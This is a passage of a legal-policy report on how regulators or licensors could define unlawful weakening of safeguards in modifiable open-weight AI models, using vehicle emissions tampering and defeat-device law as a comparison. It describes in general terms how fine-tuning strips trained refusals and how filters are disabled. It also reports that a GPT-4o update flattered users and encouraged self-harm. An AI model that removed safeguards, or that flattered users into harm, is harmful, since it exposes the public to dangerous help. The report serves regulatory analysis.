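# Defining unlawful impairment of safety features in user-modifiable AI models

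## Modifiable models, their safeguards and the comparison with vehicles

A user-modifiable AI model is one that people other than its maker can retrain, edit or run inside different software. Most modifications are ordinary adaptations. For example, a clinic might train a chat model on its own style of notes, or a games studio might train one to stay in character. Such changes can also weaken the features that stop the model from giving harmful help, and some people modify models for that purpose. To forbid this, a regulator or a licensor (a maker who sets terms for everyone who downloads its model) needs a definition of unlawful impairment that permits adaptations like the clinic's and that someone can check against an actual model.

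The law on modified open models is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science that the UK government published in February, called it unclear who should be held responsible for an open model that someone has modified for harmful purposes. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing-linked group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, still treated the question as open. Emissions law has dealt with a similar problem for longer. Owners can alter a car after they buy it, some alterations disable the pollution controls, and legislators in the United States and Europe have had to say which ones are illegal.

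### Weights, fine-tuning and open-weight release

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn a user's input into output. The developer first sets them during pre-training, which exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

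Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, usually a far smaller set, to fit it to a task. For example, a developer might continue training a general model on a large collection of radiological images. As in the original training, the process adjusts the model's existing numbers until it does better on the new examples. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on ways of improving finished models in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

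An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models open source, but the makers of most of them withhold the training data and code. Closed models stay on the maker's servers, and users reach them through an app or a programming interface. Some makers also sell fine-tuning through that interface, and customers have used it to weaken safeguards. But the maker can still monitor what customers do and withdraw the modified model.

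A developer that releases a model openly gives up both powers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A hosting site can take down a model's page, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working.

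Modifiers, meaning people or firms that change a model someone else made, range from hobbyists to multinational companies. Williams and her co-authors call them downstream developers. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 by early 2025, many apparently modified versions of others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from that site, found that 21% were of fine-tuned models and 16% were of models given additional pre-training. Another 4% were of quantized models, which store the weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper machines. About 7% of downloads were of models that had been through two or more rounds of modification. A rule that treated modification itself as suspect would therefore affect much of the normal use of these models.

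### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is any part of a model, or of the software around it, that serves to prevent harmful output. The most familiar safeguard in a model's weights is the trained refusal, which the developer creates after pre-training by fine-tuning the model to decline requests for, say, help with a weapon. This training doesn't add a separate refusal component. It adjusts the same weights that let the model write a letter or summarise a contract, and later training can adjust them again. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at most make removing them onerous. They report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes refusals by accident too.

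A developer can also protect a model by leaving harmful material out of its training data, so that the model never learns it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes working examples from biology. The makers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This protection lasts better than a refusal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through fine-tuning as models with protections added after pre-training.

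Leaving data out of training has limits that matter for any legal definition. Tse and colleagues note that a user can still give the model the missing information during use, for instance by connecting it to a document search. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, leaving data out works for whole fields of science and engineering but not for simpler tendencies, including the tendency to refuse. A maker who wants a model to decline harmful requests in general still has to rely on trained refusals, which are a more fragile safeguard than leaving data out.

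Other safeguards sit outside the weights. A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that reads requests to the main model or its answers and blocks the harmful ones. System instructions are text that an operator places before every conversation to set what the model should and should not do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and other software. Someone who downloads open weights gets a model rather than a full system, though a filter may be packaged with it.

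A user can change every one of these layers. The weights are a file on a computer that the user controls, so the user can train them further. The filter is a separate program that the user need not run. The user writes the system instructions. A determined user can even try to supply the data that was left out of training. Casper and colleagues call outside filters trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. Tse and colleagues agree but still recommend shipping them, since a filter prevents accidental misuse and deters unsophisticated users. A feature can therefore be worth protecting in law even though anyone can switch it off, as with the pollution controls on a diesel pickup.

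### Two prohibitions in vehicle law

Before a maker may sell a new type of car, it must show that the car stays within the emission limits. Traditionally it does so on a test cycle, a fixed laboratory drive during which instruments measure the exhaust. A maker can cheat by building a car that behaves well in the laboratory and badly on the road. Vehicle law forbids makers from building in a defeat device, which is a part or program that makes the emission controls work less well in use. The definition differs between laws and courts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, uses the term "manipulation device" and ties it to a vehicle that appears compliant under test but is not when driven.

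The other prohibition, on tampering, applies to everyone, including garages, parts dealers and owners. Tampering means removing or disabling a protective feature after the product has left its maker. In the United States, both prohibitions are in section 203(a) of the Clean Air Act. One paragraph forbids makers from selling a new vehicle without a certificate that it conforms to the rules. Another forbids "any person" from disabling the emission controls, or from making, selling or fitting parts that do so. Euro 7 makes the same distinction between makers and tamperers, and its definition of tampering expressly includes changes to software.

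The term "defeat device" can be confusing because American officials use it both for devices that manufacturers install and for parts that third parties sell to car owners. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in *Aftermarket Defeat Devices and Tampering are Illegal and Undermine Vehicle Emissions Controls* (2020), gives an example close to the AI case because the product was code. Performance Diesel, Inc. sold "tunes", programs that rewrote the settings of a truck's engine computer so that the owner could remove filters and catalysts. In 2019 the company settled allegations that it had sold at least 5,549 such illegal products. It paid $1.1 million, which the government had reduced because the firm could not afford more.

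### Which prohibition fits a modifier

A person who changes a downloaded model resembles the tamperer, because someone else made the product and its protections, and the modifier later removes those protections or damages them while trying to do something else. The modifier also doesn't usually deceive anyone. People who publish a model with its refusals removed tend to advertise the fact, whereas the maker's offence under Euro 7 depends on a false appearance of compliance. The prohibition on makers is still useful because it has the more developed case law on what counts as reduced effectiveness and on products that perform better in tests than in normal use.

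The comparison with vehicles is weak in several places, especially on what the law protects. A mechanic can point to a particulate filter and can change the brakes or the stereo without touching it. Trained refusals have no separate location that an ordinary modifier could avoid, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes may shift the refusals even if it doesn't intend to. The idea of tampering fits even less well when the safeguard is data left out of training, because a modifier who teaches a biology model about viruses adds the missing knowledge without removing anything.

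A knowledge requirement is also harder to apply to AI models than to vehicles. Under the Clean Air Act, disabling an emission control after the sale is an offence only if the person does it knowingly, and anyone who removes a catalytic converter knows they are disabling one. Williams and colleagues note that modifiers often have only partial knowledge of how the maker built the underlying model and may degrade its safeguards without realising. They would have to test the modified model to find out, and they have no equivalent of the certified emission limit that a garage can test a vehicle against.

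The ease of copying models, however, favours a stricter rule. Tampering with a truck increases the pollution from that truck alone, whereas a single upload can make a modified model available to anyone who wants it, including people who could never have made the change themselves. In this respect, the uploader is more like Performance Diesel than like one of its customers. Uploading also blurs the distinction between maker and user, because whoever publishes a modified model becomes a kind of maker for the next person. Casper and colleagues observe that long chains of modification and redistribution, often across borders, make it harder to say who is accountable.

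The category borrowed from vehicles therefore suits deliberate removal of safeguards fairly well but accidental loss rather badly. Impairment here means any loss of safeguard effectiveness that a modification causes, whether or not anyone intended it. Tampering is the narrower act of removing or disabling the safety feature. The rest of the argument considers whether the law should forbid impairment, tampering, or something between them.

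### Four invented models

This report tests every proposal that follows against four hypothetical examples with invented figures. All four start from the same open-weight chat model. Its harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that it answers instead of refusing, is 5%. Its maker also supplies a separate filter that catches four of every five harmful answers, which lowers the rate for the whole system to 1%.

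| Invented example | What the modifier did | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model | Fine-tuned the chat model on clinical notes | 5% | 8% |
| Fiction model | Fine-tuned the chat model to write dark stories | 5% | 20% |
| Unrestricted model | Altered the chat model only to end its refusals | 5% | 90% |
| Unfiltered deployment | Left the weights alone and switched off the filter | 1% (whole system) | 5% (whole system) |

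A sensible rule should allow the hospital model, even though its safeguards became weaker. A rule against disabling safeguards is meant to cover the unrestricted model, although a safety researcher might build the same model to study it. It is hard to say even what went wrong with the fiction model. Some of its extra answers may give real help with a crime in the form of a story, and others may only portray villains, as the modifier wanted.

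The unfiltered deployment has the same weights as the maker's release, and its final rate is 5%, the same as the chat model's at release. That is five times the filtered system's rate, while the fiction model's rate only quadrupled. In percentage points, however, the fiction model's rate rose more, by 15 compared with 4 for the unfiltered deployment, which is still more than the hospital's 3. Which modifier did the most damage depends on the baseline (the model or standard with which the modified version is compared) and on how the difference is expressed, so a legal definition would have to specify both.

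### Five views on where to draw the line

1. The first view would have the law name the protected features, such as trained refusals and filters, and forbid anyone to disable them.
2. The second would measure how much protection a model has lost and forbid any loss above a stated margin, whatever the modifier did to cause it.
3. The third asks what the modification was for, and condemns changes that aim at defeating safeguards.
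4. The fourth sets a limit on the size of the modification, for example by the amount of computing that went into it, and attaches legal duties to anyone who goes over.
5. The fifth leaves modification alone and regulates the release of models and the uses that people make of them.

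## First view: name the protected features and forbid disabling them

Under the first view, the law lists the protected features and makes it an offence to disable any of them, so nobody has to measure how much worse the product has become. The main American provision on vehicle tampering, section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act, works largely in this way.

### The elements of section 203(a)(3)

Part (A) prohibits tampering. The text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, forbids any person to remove or "render inoperative" any "device or element of design" installed in a vehicle or engine in compliance with the emission rules. The act alone is an offence until the vehicle reaches its final buyer, after which the person must have acted knowingly.

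Part (B) applies to anyone who makes, sells, offers to sell or installs a part if "a principal effect" of that part is to bypass, defeat or render inoperative one of the same protected features. The word "a" means that a part can have several principal effects, so it is no defense that a tune also adds horsepower. The standard of knowledge is also lower, since it is enough that the seller knows, or should know, that customers will use the part that way.

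An AI rule could copy this division. Someone who fine-tunes a model in private would be liable only for knowingly removing a safety feature, while someone who publishes a modified model, or a tool for modifying one, would be liable for what a competent publisher should have noticed. But the verbs in part (B) would need changing, because many people who publish modified models give them away. "Sell" and "offer to sell" don't cover a gift, although "manufacture" may still cover whoever made the model.

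A "device or element of design" can be software or a setting as well as a physical part. EPA's 2020 enforcement alert lists particulate filters, catalysts and sensors, but also the diagnostic trouble codes that a car's computer records when something fails and the engine calibrations that set the timing and pressure of fuel injection. The list ends with a catch-all for any other feature on a certified vehicle, including the specifications of the prototype that the maker tested. In practice, the protected list for each vehicle is whatever its maker submitted for approval.

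AI models have no such approval file, so somebody would have to write the list. American rules on vehicle noise suggest one way to do it. A regulation that FindLaw reproduces requires each manufacturer to list the acts that, in its own judgment, would amount to removing or disabling the noise controls, and to print a warning in the owner's manual. The manual for a 2022 Ram truck, on the website of the parts brand Mopar, lists acts "presumed to constitute tampering", including removing the air cleaner, its filter element or its ducting, and removing the muffler or tailpipe. An AI developer could publish the same kind of list alongside its weights. But a developer that disliked competitors could list much more than safety features, so a regulator would have to be able to strike items out.

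A legislator would also have to choose whom to bind. OpenJurist's *49 USC 30122* sets out the ban on disabling safety equipment such as airbags. That ban also uses the phrase "device or element of design", but it applies only to manufacturers, distributors, dealers and repair businesses, not to owners. A similar AI rule would exempt hobbyists and apply mainly to firms that modify models for others.

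### Proof without an exhaust test

The appeal of a named list is clearest when someone has to prove a violation. In July 2022, EPA (2022) announced that the manufacturer Borla Performance Exhaust would pay $1,022,500 for illegally selling exhaust parts across the United States. The parts were designed to replace catalytic converters, which typically control more than 90% of the regulated pollutants that pass through them.

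Borla settled, so no court tested the evidence. The agency would have needed to show that removing the converter, a protected feature, was a principal effect of the replacement pipe. An engineer could have established this from the pipe and its fitting instructions. The agency would also have needed to show that the firm sold the pipe and knew, or should have known, what buyers would do with it. Sales records and advertisements would have shown both. The agency would not have had to find the customers' cars or measure their emissions.

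The same records supply the count of violations. For EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), a report to state air agencies, officials took total sales figures from 26 companies and counted each "delete tune" sold as one altered truck. A delete tune is a program that lets a truck run with its emission controls removed and no warning light showing. Officials considered this assumption safe because sellers lock each program to one vehicle at a time, usually by its identification number. The agency also tested emissions from some trucks, but used the results to estimate how much extra pollution the whole group would cause.

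Knowledge is often the harder element to prove, and here too documents can supply most of the evidence. In a criminal case against six people connected with Rockwater Northeast, a Pennsylvania firm that hauled water for the oil and gas industry, prosecutors alleged a conspiracy to fit defeat devices to about thirty trucks. According to EPA, the purchases were recorded in the company's books as exhaust systems to conceal them. People who publish a model with its refusals removed usually advertise the removal, so it would be hard for them to deny knowing about it.

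For AI, the strongest argument for the first view follows from cases like Borla's. If a developer packages a filter with its model and names the filter as a protected feature, an investigator can look at a company's deployment and see whether the filter is running. The investigator doesn't need a set of harmful test requests, an agreed way of marking the answers or a limit on how much worse the answers may be. The modifier also knows before it starts work what it must leave alone, and doesn't have to wait for the result of a safety test that another laboratory might run differently.

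This argument assumes that the investigator can see the deployment. A garage has to sell its parts to someone, and anyone can inspect a published model, but when a firm runs open weights on its own machines, outsiders see only the model's answers. The law would have to give the regulator power to demand the configuration, as EPA can demand sales records and inspect premises.

### Licence clauses that protect guardrails

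Some developers have already written the first view into their licences. The chipmaker NVIDIA releases open-weight models, and several of its licences contain a clause on "guardrails", its word for safeguards. Under the version of 28 April 2025, hosted by the software company Wind River, users automatically lose their rights if they "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model. The clause also covers encryption, authentication, any other "technical limitation" and the guardrail's "hyperparameters", settings such as a filter's strictness.

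The clause is much stricter than section 203(a)(3). It has no knowledge requirement, and "reduce the efficacy of" is a far lower bar than "render inoperative", so any measurable weakening would seem to qualify. Under this clause, the hospital would have lost its licence the day its model finished training, and might never have found out.

NVIDIA later used a less strict wording in the Open Model License on its own site, which ends the user's rights only if the user weakens a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A hospital could now fine-tune the model and put its own clinical filter in front of it. This change is sensible because it lets users replace a safeguard that doesn't suit their work, much as a car owner may fit another maker's catalytic converter. But it also makes the clause harder to apply. Deciding whether the hospital's filter is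 "substantially similar" to the refusals the hospital weakened requires a test that compares how well the two work.

The words "contained in the Model" cause a different problem. A trained refusal is plainly in the model, but a filter that comes as a separate program in the same download may not be. If it isn't, the clause would cover the hospital, which damaged its model's refusals by accident, but not a company that deliberately switched the filter off.

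NVIDIA has also used other wording. The Models Community License from NVIDIA (2025), dated 15 April, lists weakening guardrails among the things users may not do. NVIDIA (2026) later issued an Open Model Agreement, dated 2 April, that describes the works it covers as "intended to be used permissively" and confirms that users may create and distribute derivative works. The company applies this agreement to some models it did not make. NVIDIA's catalogue page for *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a Z.AI model, gives the agreement as the terms for downloading and also mentions the MIT License, a very permissive open-source licence. A modifier therefore has to check the terms that come with each NVIDIA model.

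Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 3.2 models is narrower. It bars users from intentionally bypassing or removing safety measures, and from helping others to do so. Requiring intent protects the hospital. The ban on helping others works roughly as part (B) does for sellers of car parts, and would cover someone who publishes a tool for removing refusals. But the policy doesn't define "safety measures", so users have to guess whether it means the refusals, Meta's separate filter models, or both.

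All of these clauses bind only people who accept the licence, and whether a court would enforce them is a separate question. They still show that the choice of verb matters as much as the list of protected features. A modification that weakens a model's refusals without disabling them can violate a ban on reducing their efficacy but comply with a ban on disabling them.

### Statutes against circumvention

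American copyright law already has a general ban on breaking technical protections. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* defines circumventing a measure as acting to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without the copyright owner's authority. This is a lower threshold than "render inoperative", because a lock can be impaired and still work. The companion ban on trafficking is also wider than part (B) of the Clean Air Act provision. It covers anyone who offers a circumvention tool to the public or provides one, even for free, and a rule on free model uploads would need the same language.

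This law probably does not protect trained refusals. It defines an access control as a measure that requires a person to apply a password, key or similar process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to a copyrighted work. Someone who has downloaded open weights already has the work. A refusal withholds an answer that the model has not yet written, such as instructions for making a weapon, and that answer is not a copyrighted work to which the developer is trying to restrict access. The law would much more clearly cover encryption on a weights file.

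Legislators have also written tampering rules specifically for AI, to protect the marks that identify machine-made content. China's rules on labelling synthetic content, in force since September 2025, forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the required labels, and forbid supplying tools or services for doing so. The two prohibitions correspond closely to parts (A) and (B). California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to bind their licensees by contract to keep the system's ability to place a hidden disclosure in its output. If a provider learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer place the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

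California's rule is the closer model for safeguards because it protects a capability of the system, while China's protects a label on a particular picture or text. That capability suits a ban on disabling it because a system either can place the disclosure or can't, and anyone with the right detector can check a handful of outputs. Refusal is a matter of degree, since even the unmodified chat model in the invented examples answers one harmful request in twenty.

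### Whether a refusal is an element of design

The first view works well for a filter, which has a name and its own file, so someone modifying the model can leave it alone while changing everything else. Trained refusals are harder to cover this way because they have no separate place in the weights that could be listed as a protected part.

But the Clean Air Act protects more than parts. It refers to a "device *or* element of design", and the second term would add nothing if it meant only hardware. EPA's list includes trouble codes, which the engine computer generates when a sensor reading is wrong. One can argue that a refusal is similar, because the maker deliberately built it in for a known protective purpose and a certain kind of input triggers it. On this reading, a developer could name the behaviour ("the model declines to help build biological weapons") without saying where in the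 weights it is located.

Engine calibrations are an even closer parallel. Like weights, they are numbers in a file, and they serve several purposes at once. The same injection timing affects power, fuel economy and pollution. EPA explains that manufacturers balance these aims when they set the numbers, so changing them for one purpose generally upsets the balance and raises emissions. Its testing found that a tuner could triple a truck's nitrogen oxide emissions just by recalibrating the engine, with every filter and catalyst still in place. Something very similar happens to the fiction model, whose refusals are damaged unintentionally because they depend on the same weights as the behavior the modifier wanted to change.

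American law uses a test to deal with shared settings. If the calibration itself is the protected element, every performance tune alters it, including tunes that do no harm. EPA avoids punishing the harmless ones by leaving alone anyone who has a reasonable basis for believing that a part will not worsen emissions, and the obvious way to get that basis is to run the official emissions tests. So the first view can be applied to a catalytic converter without measurement, but applying it to a calibration requires measurement, if only so that people with harmless tunes can clear themselves.

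Anyone who wants to list trained refusals faces the same choice. If the list names the weights, every fine-tuned model breaks the rule, however harmless the change. Naming the behaviour makes the rule narrower, because fine-tuning is then lawful as long as the model still refuses, but somebody has to benchmark the model by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it answers.

How much testing the second option needs depends on the verb. If the offence is to render refusals inoperative, in the ordinary sense that they no longer work, a rough test will often do. A model that answers 90% of harmful requests has clearly lost its refusals, and a regulator could show this with a few dozen requests that no one would dispute are harmful. The evidence is difficult only in intermediate cases, such as a model that answers half of these requests, because "inoperative" sets no threshold for a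 court to apply. If the offence is to reduce the efficacy of refusals, nearly every modified model is a difficult case, because even a rise from 5% to 6% in the share of harmful requests answered matters.

A developer could try to avoid the problem by listing acts, as the makers of the Ram do. It might presume tampering whenever someone trains a model on data selected to end its refusals, or publishes a version described as never refusing. It could even cover subjects left out of the training data by listing the act of teaching them to the model. Such lists are practical because the regulator doesn't have to test the model. But they go out of date as people find new methods, and "selected to end its refusals" describes a purpose, so a rule that depends on it is largely a version of the third view. Listing the teaching of a subject would also hinder research, since a laboratory with good reasons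 to study viruses would commit the listed act every time it did its work.

Section 203(a)(3) covers features installed "in compliance with regulations", so it protects a feature because the maker had to install it to sell the vehicle. If no rule requires developers to build refusals into their models, a statute that forbids others to remove them would produce a strange result. One developer could lawfully release a model that never refused anything, while a modifier who turned a careful model into an identical one would break the law. A licence doesn't have this problem, because a licensor may protect whatever it likes in its own product. A regulator would probably have to start by requiring developers to include refusals.

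### What enforcement has achieved

A rule can be widely broken even when violations are easy to prove. EPA estimated in 2020 that, in the cases it had investigated, people had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, roughly 15% of the diesel pickups originally certified with those controls. Over their lifetimes, the altered trucks would emit more than 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides, as much as adding 9 million compliant trucks to the road.

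The report warns that these figures are not national estimates of tampering, because they cover only two weight classes of truck and only the firms that the agency had investigated. They also leave out trucks whose owners installed a tune but kept the hardware. The true number was therefore probably higher, though the figures may overcount by assuming that every program sold was installed in a truck.

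The agency responded mainly by pursuing suppliers. It completed 172 civil cases from fiscal year 2020 to 2023, with penalties of $55.5 million, or about $323,000 per case, according to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. It also completed 17 criminal cases, with another $5.6 million in penalties and a total of 54 months of imprisonment. The agency's examples from 2023 include civil penalties of $190,548 for Fleece Performance and $1.6 million for Flo~Pro and Thunder Diesel.

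Those sums are far below the legal maximum, which in early 2020 was $4,819 for each defeat device. In February of that year, according to EPA, a judge ordered Freedom Performance, a web-based distributor that had not defended the case, to pay $7.058 million for 13,928 violations, or about $507 per device. Spartan Diesel's 2018 penalty of $4.1 million for 5,000 violations comes to $820 per device. A seller may well earn more than that on each sale, and many firms can't pay even the reduced amount.

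Counting devices would be harder for AI. A delete tune unlocks one truck, so a court can count the affected trucks from the seller's records. A modified model is uploaded once and copied an unknown number of times, so a court could reasonably count either one violation or a hundred thousand. Remedies would also be weaker. EPA reported that Punch It Performance and Tuning's 2020 settlement required it to pay $850,000, surrender the computer code for its products, and stop supporting the ones it had sold. Surrendering the code stops a firm from selling more tunes, but surrendering a model's weights would do little once thousands of people had downloaded them.

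In January 2026 the federal government gave up criminal enforcement against defeat devices. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reported that Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, had ordered prosecutors on 21 January to bring no more criminal charges over the devices and to drop the pending ones. The order affected more than a dozen cases and over twenty investigations. The head of enforcement at EPA gave his staff a matching instruction.

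The legal reason matters to anyone drafting a list of protected features. Prosecutors had brought the criminal charges under a different section of the Act from 203(a)(3). That section makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device that the Act requires, and prosecutors had applied it to the diagnostic software that turns on the "check engine" light. Tracy Coiteux, a body-shop owner appealing her conviction, argued that the Act does not require anyone to maintain this software after the sale. The Justice Department came to agree with her. Career lawyers at EPA disagreed, writing in an internal memo that Congress had meant vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use as well as when new. The appeal court had not ruled when the order went out. Lawyers could not agree on whether the Act protected a particular piece of software, even though the product was physical and the statute was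 decades old.

The order left the civil prohibition in place. Guillén (2026), in *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*, reported that civil enforcement might continue, and it has. On 3 March 2026, a federal court in Connecticut granted the government a default judgment against Street Diesel Performance under part (B) (case record in AI Analytics, *Street Diesel Performance*). Nine days later, in a criminal case, Rudy's Performance Parts won an early end to its probation and relief from its unpaid fines. The government did not oppose the request, and Sidley (2026), the company's law firm, linked the result to the new policy. A supplier of defeat devices in the United States now risks a federal penalty but, as long as the policy lasts, not a federal prison sentence for tampering with the software.

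### The four models under this view

The verdicts below assume that the list names both the trained refusals and the packaged filter. They depend on whether the law forbids disabling a listed feature, as the Clean Air Act does, or reducing its efficacy, as NVIDIA's clause does.

| Invented example | If the offence is knowingly disabling a listed feature | If the offence is reducing its efficacy |
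|---|---|---|
| Hospital model (5% to 8%) | Lawful | Unlawful, unless the hospital adds a similar safeguard |
| Fiction model (5% to 20%) | Probably lawful | Unlawful, unless the studio adds a similar safeguard |
| Unrestricted model (5% to 90%) | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Unfiltered deployment (1% to 5%) | Unlawful | Unlawful, if the filter counts as part of the model |

The stricter wording is unusable on its own because the hospital would violate it through a three-percentage-point change that it didn't intend and may not have noticed. A replacement clause like NVIDIA's helps, but then whether the hospital broke the rule depends on how good its replacement is.

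The wording from the Clean Air Act works better. It allows the hospital model and prohibits the unrestricted one, and neither result requires a precise measurement. Safety researchers would need an express exemption to make the unrestricted model, because "knowingly" refers to what a person knew, not why they acted. The fiction model would probably be allowed because it still declines four in five harmful requests, but the list doesn't help determine whether it should be.

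The result for the unfiltered deployment is the hardest to defend. Its operator knowingly switched off a listed feature, which is the clearest breach of the four, yet the system answers 5% of harmful requests, a quarter of the fiction model's rate. It also behaves exactly like a system whose operator downloaded the chat model and never installed the filter, and so disabled nothing. A regulator could treat the two operators alike by requiring everyone who deploys the model to run the filter, but that rule would govern how people use models and would apply even to operators who had modified nothing.

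## Second view: measure how much protection was lost

Under the second view, a regulator would measure how much protection a modified model has lost instead of looking for a disabled feature. American and European vehicle law each have one definition of this kind, written for manufacturers' defeat devices.

### The American and European definitions

The US Code of Federal Regulations (§ 86.1803-01) defines a defeat device in two steps. It first defines an "auxiliary emission control device" as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or some other condition in order to turn on, turn off, delay or adjust part of the emission controls. Such a device is legal in itself, but it becomes a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. Article 3(10) of the EU's Regulation 715/2007,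 which covers Euro 5 and Euro 6 cars, combines both steps in one sentence with almost the same wording. Both laws exempt some devices, including certain ones that protect the engine from damage.

Under either definition, an investigator has to identify a device and show that it reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system, relative to some baseline, under normal conditions of use. The device can be almost anything, since the American regulation counts even "the results of systems interaction" as an element of design. The reduction must be in the effectiveness of the system as a whole, so a car that relies less on one component and more on another does not necessarily meet the definition.

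Neither definition gives a baseline. Under a companion American rule on defeat devices, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), the baseline is the effectiveness that the same vehicle achieves on the official driving cycles, and the maker of a suspect vehicle must show that its design doesn't unnecessarily reduce it. The legal emission limit is another possible baseline, but it may not apply outside the laboratory. In the English litigation over diesel cars, both sides agreed that the vehicles did not have to meet the test limits outside the test (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026).

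The American rule also quantifies the reduction in cool weather. Between 25 °F and 68 °F, it uses a straight line from the standard for cold tests to the standard for warm ones. As an invented example, suppose a car may emit 10 grams of carbon monoxide per mile in the cold and 4 in the warm. Halfway between the two temperatures, the line is at 7 grams. If the car emits 8 grams there, it is above the line, and EPA may investigate its design. If it emits 11 grams, it exceeds even the cold standard, and the rule treats it as having a defeat device without further investigation. For some other pollutants, exceeding the cold standard creates only a presumption that the maker can rebut.

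### How the EU's highest court read the words

The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 3(10) in *CLCV*, a 2020 case about software that recognised the approval test. Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) describes the Court's reading as broad. Under that reading, a device that improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device even if it occasionally does so in normal driving too.

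*CLCV* left open a harder case, in which the software reacts to the weather rather than to the test. *GSMB Invest* (2022), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from the sale of a Volkswagen Caddy in Austria. The car had exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces nitrogen oxides by sending part of the exhaust back through the engine to burn again. After a software update in 2017, the system worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. Outside those conditions, recirculation fell linearly to zero and emissions rose above the legal limits.

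The Court held that the temperature window was a defeat device. It readily found that the software was a device, because it sensed temperature and altitude and adjusted the recirculation valve accordingly. The parties mostly argued over the meaning of "normal use". The dealer contended that it meant the conditions of the approval test, which at the time consisted of four urban cycles and one extra-urban cycle. The Court held that it meant real driving in conditions usual in the European Union, where nobody in the case disputed that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres are normal. In support, it cited a rule that makers must show their nitrogen oxide treatment gets hot enough within 400 seconds of a cold start at −7 °C.

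The dealer had also disputed the facts, saying that the software measured the air entering the engine, which is about 5 °C warmer than the air outside, so the controls worked fully down to 10 °C and then faded gradually until −5 °C. The Court left that question to the Austrian judges and answered on the facts they had supplied. The dealer also said that every maker of Euro 5 diesels used such a window and that the German authority had approved it, but this did not help its case. An effect-based definition can make a whole industry's normal practice unlawful, which matters here because nearly everyone who adapts a model uses some form of fine-tuning.

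The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025) concerned another temperature window but did not change the definition. It dealt with liability and compensation, and held that official approval of a vehicle does not exempt its maker from liability for an unlawful defeat device, according to the heading of the court's *Press Release No 100/25* (2025). In July 2026 an English judge declined to follow *GSMB Invest* and adopted a much narrower reading, according to *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026) by One Essex Court, the barristers' chambers that represented Nissan.

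### A numerical rule for AI models

For AI, the equivalent rule would treat a modification as an unlawful impairment if it raised the harmful-answer rate in ordinary use above the baseline by more than a stated number of percentage points. A tester would send the same harmful requests to the baseline and modified versions and compare the share that each answers.

The AI rule has to drop the sensing requirement in the vehicle definitions. A defeat device senses a condition and adjusts the controls in response, but a fine-tuned model's refusals are usually weaker under all conditions. A rule that kept the requirement would therefore not cover the unrestricted model. Without it, the AI rule is broader than the defeat-device definitions and resembles a tampering ban that has a numerical threshold.

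The baseline is easier to obtain for a model than for a car. The original weights are a file that doesn't wear out, so a tester can run the original and modified versions side by side. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal study of modified models under the EU's AI Act, Hacker and Holweg point out that anyone who keeps the base version can check whether a harmful answer comes from the original model or the later changes.

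However, using the original model as the baseline can prohibit one modified model while allowing a much less safe one. Suppose the rule allows the share of harmful requests a model answers to rise by up to five percentage points. Someone who raises one model's share from 5% to 11% breaks the rule, while someone who raises another's from 60% to 64% complies, although the second model answers almost six times as many harmful requests. A fixed ceiling for all models would avoid this, but it could also prohibit a modification that lowered the second model's share from 60% to 30%. The original is still the better baseline for a rule about modification, because the comparison isolates what the modifier did.

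A chain of modifications makes the choice harder. Suppose five people modify a model in turn, and each raises the rate by four points, taking it from 5% to 25%. None of them exceeds the margin relative to the version they downloaded, but the second modifier already exceeds it relative to the maker's release, despite doing no more damage than the first. The maker's release is probably the right baseline for anyone who publishes weights, since otherwise a series of small losses could remove the refusals entirely without anyone breaking the law. But each modifier would then have to find out how much of the margin the earlier ones had used up.

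### Proposals to measure change under the AI Act

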